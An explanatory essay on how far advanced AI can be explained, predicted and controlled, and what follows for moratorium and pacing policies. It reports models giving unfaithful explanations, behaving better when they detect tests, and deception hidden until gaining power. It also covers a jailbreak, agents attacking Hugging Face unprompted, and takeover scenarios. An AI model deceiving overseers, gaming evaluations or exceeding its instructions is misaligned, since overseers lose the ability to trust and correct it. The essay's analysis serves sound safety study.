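# Limits of explaining and controlling advanced AI, and what they imply for governance

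## What it means to explain, predict and control an AI system

Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far people can explain and control it. Some researchers argue that people will never fully explain, predict or control the most advanced systems. Others answer that research can narrow the limits, or that societies have long managed technologies they understood poorly. The dispute matters for policy because governments must decide whether to forbid such systems, slow their development, regulate them or own them, and each choice depends on a view of what people can know about a machine and make it do. Much of the disagreement is about what "explain", "predict" and "control" mean, since each verb covers several abilities.

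### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is made differently from ordinary software. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates the difference with a food delivery app in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas no programmer writes the rule a language model uses to summarise a financial document.

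What developers do write is a training procedure. The model is a neural network, a set of connected nodes arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection is a number that engineers call a weight. A frontier model has billions of them or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, describes the stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For a language model the usual exercise is to predict the next word. The algorithm measures the error L, works out for each weight w how fast L would rise if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

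new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η sets the step size. The formula has no term for grammar, chemistry or honesty, and the network's behaviour in these areas results from an immense number of small corrections. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They then connect it to other software. A model that can run code, use websites or operate other tools to carry out a task is called an agent.

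After training, the developer has every number in the model and can copy or alter any of them, but is far from understanding what they do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers. This is partly because networks represent more concepts than they have nodes, so a single node usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers have found combinations of nodes, called features, that correspond more cleanly to concepts. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

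Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its inner workings. Many AI models are black boxes to outsiders because their owners keep them secret, but the owners cannot follow their inner workings either. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, attributes this opacity to the models' mathematical complexity and concludes that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output.

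### Explaining an output, a mechanism or a whole system

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. A customer whose bank turned down a loan application wants to know why the bank's AI system gave that one application a low score. The engineer who maintains the system wants to know what happens inside it when it scores an application. A regulator may want an account that holds for every application the system could receive.

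Explaining a single output is the least ambitious of these tasks. Tran describes image classifiers that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. The snow explains the error, and an engineer can act on that explanation, but it leaves nearly everything else about the classifier unexplained.

Interpretability is the research field that tries to understand how trained models produce their outputs, mainly by studying their internal mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model completed it with "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers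 suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result supports the explanation, because the answer could have stayed the same. However, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic has since claimed to read part of a model's internal state more directly. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), the company told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and found "bridge" and "California" in what it calls the model's J-Space. The article's evidence comes from the company's own video.

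Explaining a whole system is a much larger task. According to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), a completely faithful explanation would have to describe all of the system's behaviour and distinguish the system from every other. Even two chatbots that gave identical answers to every question but one would need different explanations. The paper notes that existing methods do not aim for such a complete explanation.

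### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either quality without the other.

A model's explanation of its answer can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths through the network. One estimated the sum at about 92, while the other worked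 out that the last digit must be 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gave 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do them by a separate process.

An inaccurate explanation of a model's reasoning matters more in a courtroom than when a chatbot explains how it adds. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst possible outcome in this case. The judge can't catch the fault by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not have needed it.

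An explanation of a model needs an independent check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) counts a check as independent only if it could refute the explanation. One such check, which the paper takes from earlier work, replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If an explanation method gives the same output afterwards, it was not explaining the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. It will therefore differ from that reasoning on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, and propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs. On that view, a proof that no complete explanation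 exists would not settle whether the bank's customer can have an adequate one.

### Predicting averages, actions and rare failures

Average performance is often the easiest thing to predict. A chess program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, depends in a roughly regular way on how many moves ahead the program searches. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites this relation as a way to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

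Predicting the program's next move is much harder. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, explains why using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who build a player stronger than themselves therefore cannot foresee its moves unaided. They can still predict that it will try to win, and the stronger it is, the more confident they can be that it will succeed. *Belief in Intelligence*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about people. A passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city cannot tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but still expects to arrive.

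*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof that no person can exactly and consistently predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof applies only to an unaided mind, so it doesn't rule out running a copy of the system on the same input and observing what it does. Yampolskiy also grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

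Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers could foresee the direction of its play because they understood the criterion by which it chose its moves. Nobody writes such a criterion into a frontier model. Training shapes whatever takes its place, and developers have to infer it, largely from the model's behaviour.

Rare failures are a separate problem because tests can easily miss them. If a system fails harmfully once in 10,000 tasks on average, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no failures (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). Yet the same system would fail about 1,000 times a day if it performed ten million tasks a day. A developer could know the average success rate almost exactly and still not know which tasks will fail or how badly.

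The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in tests than in real use.

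### Full control and adequate control

Full control would guarantee that a system does what its controllers want in every situation. Yampolskiy concludes from his proof that unpredictability permanently rules out "100% safe AI", though he thinks people can still work towards safer AI. The proof does not establish that 100% safe AI is impossible, because people can sometimes guarantee a property of a system's actions without predicting the actions themselves. For example, a chess program whose code allows only legal moves will never make an illegal one, even if nobody can predict which move it will choose. It is much less clear whether anyone can set such limits on an agent with internet access.

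Adequate control is control good enough to keep the expected harm of a particular use below a stated level. In the simplest case:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of failure per use × average damage per failure

A system that handles a million requests a month and fails on one in every 100,000 will fail ten times a month. If it sorts holiday photographs, nobody will mind. If it calculates doses for hospital patients, ten failures may be intolerable, even though the failure rate is the same. An assessment of the risk is only as good as the estimated probability of failure, and for rare failures that is often the figure people know least about. When the possible damage is enormous, a small error in that estimate can outweigh every other factor in the assessment. Much of the disagreement about whether adequate control is achievable stems from uncertainty about the probability of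 such failures.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, use a related idea, "meaningful human control", which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand how a system makes decisions, can intervene effectively and remain answerable for the outcome. They match the degree of control to the risk. They would let AI handle data entry alone, have people supervise it in content moderation, and leave the final decision to people when it helps operate surgical robots.

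All of this concerns one system and the people who run it. Controlling a technology that many parties build is a different problem, because a company can switch off its own model but not a rival's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the clearest case, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards and run them where nobody is monitoring.

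### Why the three abilities come apart

Explanation, prediction and control do not always depend on one another. Deep Blue's makers knew that it would try to win but could not predict its moves, and doctors can use a drug safely before anyone knows its mechanism. Liu and Xu come close to making each depend on the one before when they say that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the system decides.

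People can also explain an AI system's behaviour without being able to control it. Anthropic traced how a coded prompt had tricked Claude into starting an answer about bombs. Features that favour grammatical, coherent text helped push the model to finish its sentence before it refused. This explains one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) but does not by itself prevent the next. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which lists unpredictability among many impossibility results, likewise treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it. A limit on one ability is therefore evidence of a limit on another only if a further argument connects them.

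### From a limit to a policy

Justifying a policy by the limits of AI requires different evidence for each of three claims: that the limit exists, that it matters for safety in a given use, and that a given institution would handle it better than the alternatives. Theorems and experiments can help show whether a limit exists. Some of these theorems concern undecidable questions, which no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. But these results cannot show that the limit makes a system for reading X-rays dangerous. If the system were dangerous, choosing between a ban, a licence and state ownership would still require comparing how much each would reduce the danger.

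Writers who agree that today's models are opaque disagree about different steps in this argument. Yampolskiy regards unpredictability as permanent. Amodei thinks research may solve the problem of opacity, and would bet on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he considers it "basically unacceptable" to remain ignorant of how highly autonomous systems work. Tran expects opacity to last and would manage it through certification, auditing and disclosure, modelled on drug regulation. The comparison with drugs is good evidence that institutions can function without full explanations, but weaker evidence that they would outperform a ban or slower development, as the last step requires.

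Four positions on what to do dominate the debate. Supporters of a moratorium, a ban on building a class of systems until developers meet stated conditions, argue that nobody can control advanced AI and nobody should build it. Supporters of pacing think research can ease the limits on explaining and controlling AI if developers slow down and admit outside inspectors while it catches up. Those who see AI as one opaque technology among many think governments can regulate it like the others, without waiting for full explanations. Supporters of public ownership argue that the state should take over AI that private firms cannot control, through anything from a minority shareholding to full nationalisation.

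## The view that advanced AI cannot be controlled and should not be built

The case for a moratorium starts from the claim that people cannot control a system much more intelligent than they are. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended that claim in papers from 2019 to 2022 and in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He writes mainly about superintelligence, especially one that keeps improving itself. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he grants that people can fully explain and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the hardest case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. However, a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show whether people can control the models on sale today.

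### Accurate explanations and understandable ones

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing all hundred, with the network's weights, would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation naming only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them. For a network with billions of weights, the only fully accurate explanation is a copy of the network.

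Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full record of the model and its data, yet keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a form of lossless compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without giving two of them the same code. Some decisions therefore cannot be compressed into a shorter explanation. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but he objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best decision, and that doing so could be unsafe.

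The counting argument is sound as mathematics, but it doesn't show that a lender's decisions are among those whose explanations can't be shortened. It also depends on the applicant needing a complete explanation. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the result can get a short, accurate answer, for example that the network would have approved the loan if the deposit had been £10,000 larger. The lender can check this by running the network again with the new figure.

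Yampolskiy also argues that people may fail to understand an accurate explanation. A superintelligent chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is a proof, and proofs can be too long for anyone to check or too complex for anyone to follow. People would then be like a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets a simplified answer or a false one. However, most explanations are not proofs. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that grades dozens of such results, lists both of his claims about explanation as unproven, partly for this reason. The grading carries some weight because Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey.

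The survey also makes its own argument that a dishonest system could pick a harmful decision for which an innocent explanation is available. Several accounts simpler than the full record of the computation will fit any decision, and the person checking it cannot tell which of them is true. The system could exploit this better the more it knew about the checker. Brcic and Yampolskiy offer only a proof sketch, and a checker who can look inside the model is better placed than the one they describe. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, tested their account of Claude's answer about Austin by altering the model's internal features. Even so, the danger in the sketch is more serious than complexity, because an overseer who relies on the system's own explanations could approve harmful decisions.

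### Predicting a more intelligent system

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can exactly and consistently predict a superintelligence, outlined earlier, depends on two premises. The first is that anyone who could predict the system's decisions could also make them, which fails if they predict them by running a copy of the system. The second is that anyone who could make the same decisions would be as smart as the system, which depends on what "smart" means. Even if both premises hold, the proof shows only that some decisions can't be predicted, and people might still predict nearly all the others. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They also ask how much predictability would be enough, short of perfection, which the proof doesn't address.

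A further objection is that unpredictable actions can have predictable results. Yampolskiy accepts this, citing work in physics by Israeli and Goldenfeld. They studied processes whose detailed behaviour nobody can work out without running them, and found that some were predictable on a coarser scale. But he argues that knowing the result is not enough for safety, because there are many ways to reach any desired outcome and he thinks the great majority have harmful side effects. For example, a driver may get a passenger to the airport but run red lights on the way.

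This answer is stronger than the proof, but it changes what people need to predict. The passenger only has to foresee whether the driver will do something dangerous, not every turn. *Unpredictability of AI* does not prove that people can never foresee that much. A later essay that builds on Yampolskiy's work, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, argues that the task gets harder as systems become more capable, because people must predict their goals or actions more precisely to be safe enough. If that is right, methods of prediction have to improve as fast as the systems do, and experiments are needed to find out whether they will.

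### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This definition covers both safety and authority, and he argues that people cannot fully have both. In his example, a passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!", and the car's response depends on the kind of control it is under.

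| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Safety, because the car takes a dangerous order literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the side of the road | Some authority, because the car decides how to obey |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger wants a toilet | More authority, because the car acts on its guess about what the passenger means |
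| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, believing that a workout would do the passenger good | All authority over the decision |

Yampolskiy regards explicit control as unsafe and also offers a proof that it is impossible. Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out the order. He concludes that it is uncontrolled in both cases. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

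The proof establishes very little about AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it works only in "degenerate conditions" and applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's control over themselves. A sergeant who shouted "Disobey!" at a recruit would create the same paradox, but armies control their soldiers well enough to function. The survey leaves open whether the other three kinds of control are possible.

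Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He calls present humanity H0 and the improved version H10000000. People alive today might reject the values of H10000000, which would put them in conflict with a system that served those values. For example, the improved humanity might decide that nobody should have children. He concludes that a superintelligent adviser would have to force its values on people or replace them with others who shared those values. But an adviser can be useful because it knows more, even if it wants the same things people do. Patients take advice from doctors who know far more medicine than they do, and can still refuse treatment. The analogy fails if people can't make the adviser accept a refusal, and the four-way classification doesn't show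 whether they could.

Implicit and aligned control lie between the extremes and, in Yampolskiy's view, guarantee neither safety nor authority. He allows for a compromise in which people give up some of a system's capability in return for more control over it. Such a system, he writes, could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. This comes close to conceding that adequate control is possible for some systems. He does not accept it for superintelligence because he thinks there is "no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at risk.

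He also argues that an AI system that obeys malicious users is dangerous, while one that refuses them will not fully obey any user. Existing products already accept some requests and refuse others, so no user has full control of them. But few people would call a chatbot uncontrolled because it refuses to help build a bomb.

### What finite tests can show

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a similar conclusion about testing, without assuming superintelligence, in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025). Arvan argues that a language model can face an effectively unlimited number of prompts and situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. Whatever they observe will fit many different rules that the model might have learned. He compares "tell humans the truth" with "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity",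 after which the model lies. Both rules predict the same behaviour until the model gains that power, and no test has put a model in that position, so testing has not distinguished them. He thinks research on a model's inner workings has the same weakness, because it too relies on a finite set of observations.

The problem is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far supports the claim that emeralds are green, but it equally supports the claim that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Nobody concludes from this that emeralds will turn blue. If Arvan's argument ruled out trust in AI, it would also rule out trust in bridges and colleagues, because people judge those from a finite record too.

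Brcic and Yampolskiy explain the force of such arguments by describing the "no free lunch" theorems as a formal version of Goodman's riddle. These theorems show that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Some methods can do better when the problems have structure. Training is not equally likely to produce every possible rule, and a rule that includes an arbitrary date is more complicated than one without it. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes using this difference in complexity to solve the riddle, but philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

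A more worrying version of Arvan's example, though, is the rule "behave well while being tested". Unlike the rule about blue emeralds, it isn't arbitrary, because a model that can recognise tests could learn it from being rewarded for good behaviour in them. Evaluation awareness therefore supports Arvan's argument better than the infinite number of possible rules does. It also makes the question empirical, since researchers can look for signs that a model has detected a test and try to build tests that it doesn't detect.

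Arvan himself does not call for a ban. He thinks the only way to get adequately aligned behaviour from AI is the way people get it from one another, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. So someone can accept an impossibility argument and still want to govern AI rather than forbid it.

### Overseers who cannot keep up

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He says current systems may have one or two of these, but a system with all three at or above the level of the best humans could replace people entirely. He also argues that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and form larger and more effective groups.

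His later essay *Control Inversion* lists five things people must be able to do to control a system meaningfully: understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do none of these reliably with a superintelligence. They would be up against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, and he expects them to lose no matter what restrictions they start with. The power that a company or government hoped to gain from the system would pass to the system instead.

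An advanced system's speed would make it hard to oversee even if it were not working against its overseer. A system that worked 200 times as fast as a person would do 1,600 hours of work, or 40 working weeks, while its overseer slept for eight hours. In the morning the overseer could approve the work from a summary or delay it to check the details. Competition would push organisations towards approving summaries, so the overseer's authority would become a formality without anyone taking it away.

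People control some things that move faster than they can follow. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, so no official has to watch each trade. This works because the exchange can specify the trigger in advance and because traders aren't collectively trying to get around the rule. Aguirre's argument is strongest where neither condition holds, as with a general-purpose agent that pursues open-ended goals and has reasons to avoid being stopped.

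His claim that people and AI would be opponents has also been disputed. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into relationships other than conquest. It concludes that even an AI with its own goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. The argument depends on both sides being powerful, which Aguirre doubts. Even if the post is right, it implies that people would survive alongside such a system, not that they would control it.

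### From the limits to a moratorium

Yampolskiy connects these arguments to policy through the burden of proof. He says computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it, but he has found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. Supporters of a moratorium conclude that a company should have to show that it can control superintelligence before building it.

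In his Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls for a global pause in frontier AI development while people debate what to do. He reads Yampolskiy's 2022 paper as showing that the control problem has no solution, so any safeguard will work only with some probability. He also expects AI to pass from human level to superintelligence almost overnight and to exploit any gap in its safeguards. When Hunt put his argument to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is whether a safeguard is good enough. Yampolskiy took a milder view than Hunt, telling him that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2, and that this could still be better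 than nothing.

Hunt claims more than his source supports. Yampolskiy writes that the control problem is unsolvable, but in the same paper he also writes that researchers do not currently know its status "with any degree of confidence". The second statement fits the evidence better. The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible, and engineers rely on many machines whose safety nobody has proved mathematically. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Christiano adds that such a proof would be useful because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

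A moratorium doesn't require proof that advanced AI cannot be controlled, however. Deciding who must provide the evidence determines who bears the risk while the answer is unknown. Regulators put that burden on drug companies without assuming that new drugs are harmful, and they accept clinical trials rather than mathematical proof. The reason for treating superintelligence the same way is that a failure could be enormous and irreversible. The hard part is choosing a standard of evidence that developers could in principle meet.

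The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement names no body to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus and no means of enforcing the ban. It also treats whether superintelligence can be controlled as an open question. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible in principle, scientists would never honestly reach that consensus, and the ban would be permanent.

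The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that deals with enforcement. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Members would track specialised AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits on training harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI applications.

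### Objections to a moratorium

The most common practical objection to a ban is that if only the countries most worried about safety stop, a less worried country may build the first superintelligence. MIRI proposes bringing in the two leading powers from the start, so that neither has to stop alone, but it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Supporters can also reply that anyone who expects superintelligence to be dangerous needs some way to restrain other builders, whether or not they favour a ban. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a provably safe AI would not protect the world, because someone could copy it and remove the safeguards, or build an unsafe one independently.

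The treaty's limit on computing is easier to verify than its ban on research. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Research is harder to detect because a few people can come up with a new training method. It also undermines the limit on computing, since better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. MIRI's proposed ban on research responds to this problem, but it would require much more intrusive inspection and restrict what scientists may study. MIRI accepts that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Detection also doesn't stop a determined state, and the coalition would have to decide whether to respond with sanctions or force.

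The remaining objection is that a ban would delay or prevent benefits such as new medical treatments. One reply is to narrow the ban. Aguirre sees the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a ban based on his account could allow a highly capable system that only designs drugs. This reduces the loss of benefits but doesn't eliminate it, because a general system might find treatments that narrower ones would miss.

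Supporters also reply that extinction, unlike a ban, is irreversible. That is a good reason for caution when the risk is substantial, but it doesn't establish how large the risk must be to justify a ban. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that guarantees of safety can be probabilistic but not perfect, and ask how high the probability must be. They compare this question to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If any chance of extinction were enough to justify a ban, no evidence of safety could justify lifting it. A moratorium with conditions for ending it therefore needs a stated level of acceptable risk, so its supporters still have to decide how much control is adequate, which the impossibility arguments seemed to make unnecessary.

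## The view that the limits can be narrowed if development is paced

Supporters of pacing agree that nobody understands today's frontier models well enough, but they think this is because the science is young, not because the limits are permanent. If they are right, a few extra years before AI becomes dangerous could make a large difference, because researchers might develop better methods in that time. Some researchers hope to interpret the networks that companies already train, while others want to build systems that people can prove are safe.

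### Reading trained models

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) makes the best-known case for learning to read models' internal workings. It argues that many of AI's risks follow from its opacity. Training might teach a model to deceive people, and its developers could not rule this out by talking to it. Amodei compares that to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix any problems, and scan it again. Amodei warns against training a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would stop being an independent check.

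His evidence included an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the evidence is modest because the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet that a dependable scan would be possible within five to ten years, which means by some point between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

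Progress since then has been partial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic examined the model's internals before release and found that features for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested less often and in some cases behaved worse. The tools had revealed an influence on the model's behaviour that its output did not always mention. But Anthropic could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from recognising the tests.

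Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI by itself and should be one safeguard among several. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that in September 2026 Amodei still counted interpretability among the areas that needed more resources. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its 2027 goal, because nobody can count the problems that no method has found.

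### Building systems with proofs of safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro instead propose running powerful AI only with a mathematical proof that it meets stated requirements. Finding the proof might take superhuman ability, but a short program can check it step by step. People could therefore have an untrusted AI search for the proof and would need to trust only the checker.

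In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

A hot-water tank shows how the parts work together. Suppose a neural network switches the heater on and off to save money, and the specification is that the water must never exceed 70°C. The world model has three assumptions: the water warms by at most 0.5°C a minute with the heater on, it never warms with the heater off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1°C. Once a minute, a few lines of ordinary code that the network can't override check the thermometer and, if it reads above 65°C, cut the heater's power for the next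 minute.

The proof starts from a tank at 66.5°C or below:

- If the water is at 66°C or below, another minute of heating takes it to 66.5°C at most.
- If the water is above 66°C, the thermometer must read above 65°C, so the code cuts the power and the water gets no hotter.

In both cases the water is still at 66.5°C or below at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check. A tank that starts cold will therefore never reach 70°C. Proving this does not require explaining how the network decides.

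The usual objection is that the physical world and human harm are hard to describe this way. If the heater's switch sticks on, the water will pass 70°C even though the proof is valid, because the world model is wrong. The specification can also leave out a harm. A network that kept the water at 35°C to save money would satisfy the specification but allow Legionella, the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, to breed in the tank. An engineer can fix both faults by adding a second switch and a minimum temperature. But nobody knows how to write a world model of all the people a general-purpose agent might deal with, or a formula for every way it could harm them.

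Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They would include uncertainty in the model so that the verifier could put an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than prove that none will occur. A specification could also prohibit a few particular catastrophes without defining harm in general. Undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that works for every program, but engineers can choose to build programs that come with proofs. These replies work well for chips, software and machines with a few measurable quantities, but are weakest for general-purpose agents, which cause the most concern.

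### The argument for buying time

Both approaches need years of research. In 2025, Amodei hoped to get those years from an American lead over China. He thought that limits on chip exports could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make AI safer. He doubted that companies would slow down by themselves. He saw no truly compelling evidence of danger yet, and accordingly proposed only light regulation. In January 2026, he was still saying that laws should start with transparency (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

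He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, agents OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The essay gives no calculation to support this personal forecast.

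Amodei says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because he could not see how researchers would have used the time. Models were then too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how far behind the research is. Suppose reliable methods are five years away and dangerous systems are two. Halving the pace of AI development would give researchers four years, which is still one too few, and the shortfall would grow if safety research also slowed. Amodei's own dates leave a similar gap, since adding two years to 2027 gives 2029, and the earlier of his deadlines for a dependable scan is 2030. Pacing could still succeed if the research went faster than he predicted, perhaps with the help of AI, or if other safeguards were good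 enough in the meantime.

### What supporters have asked for

Companies find it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Every company might prefer that all slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

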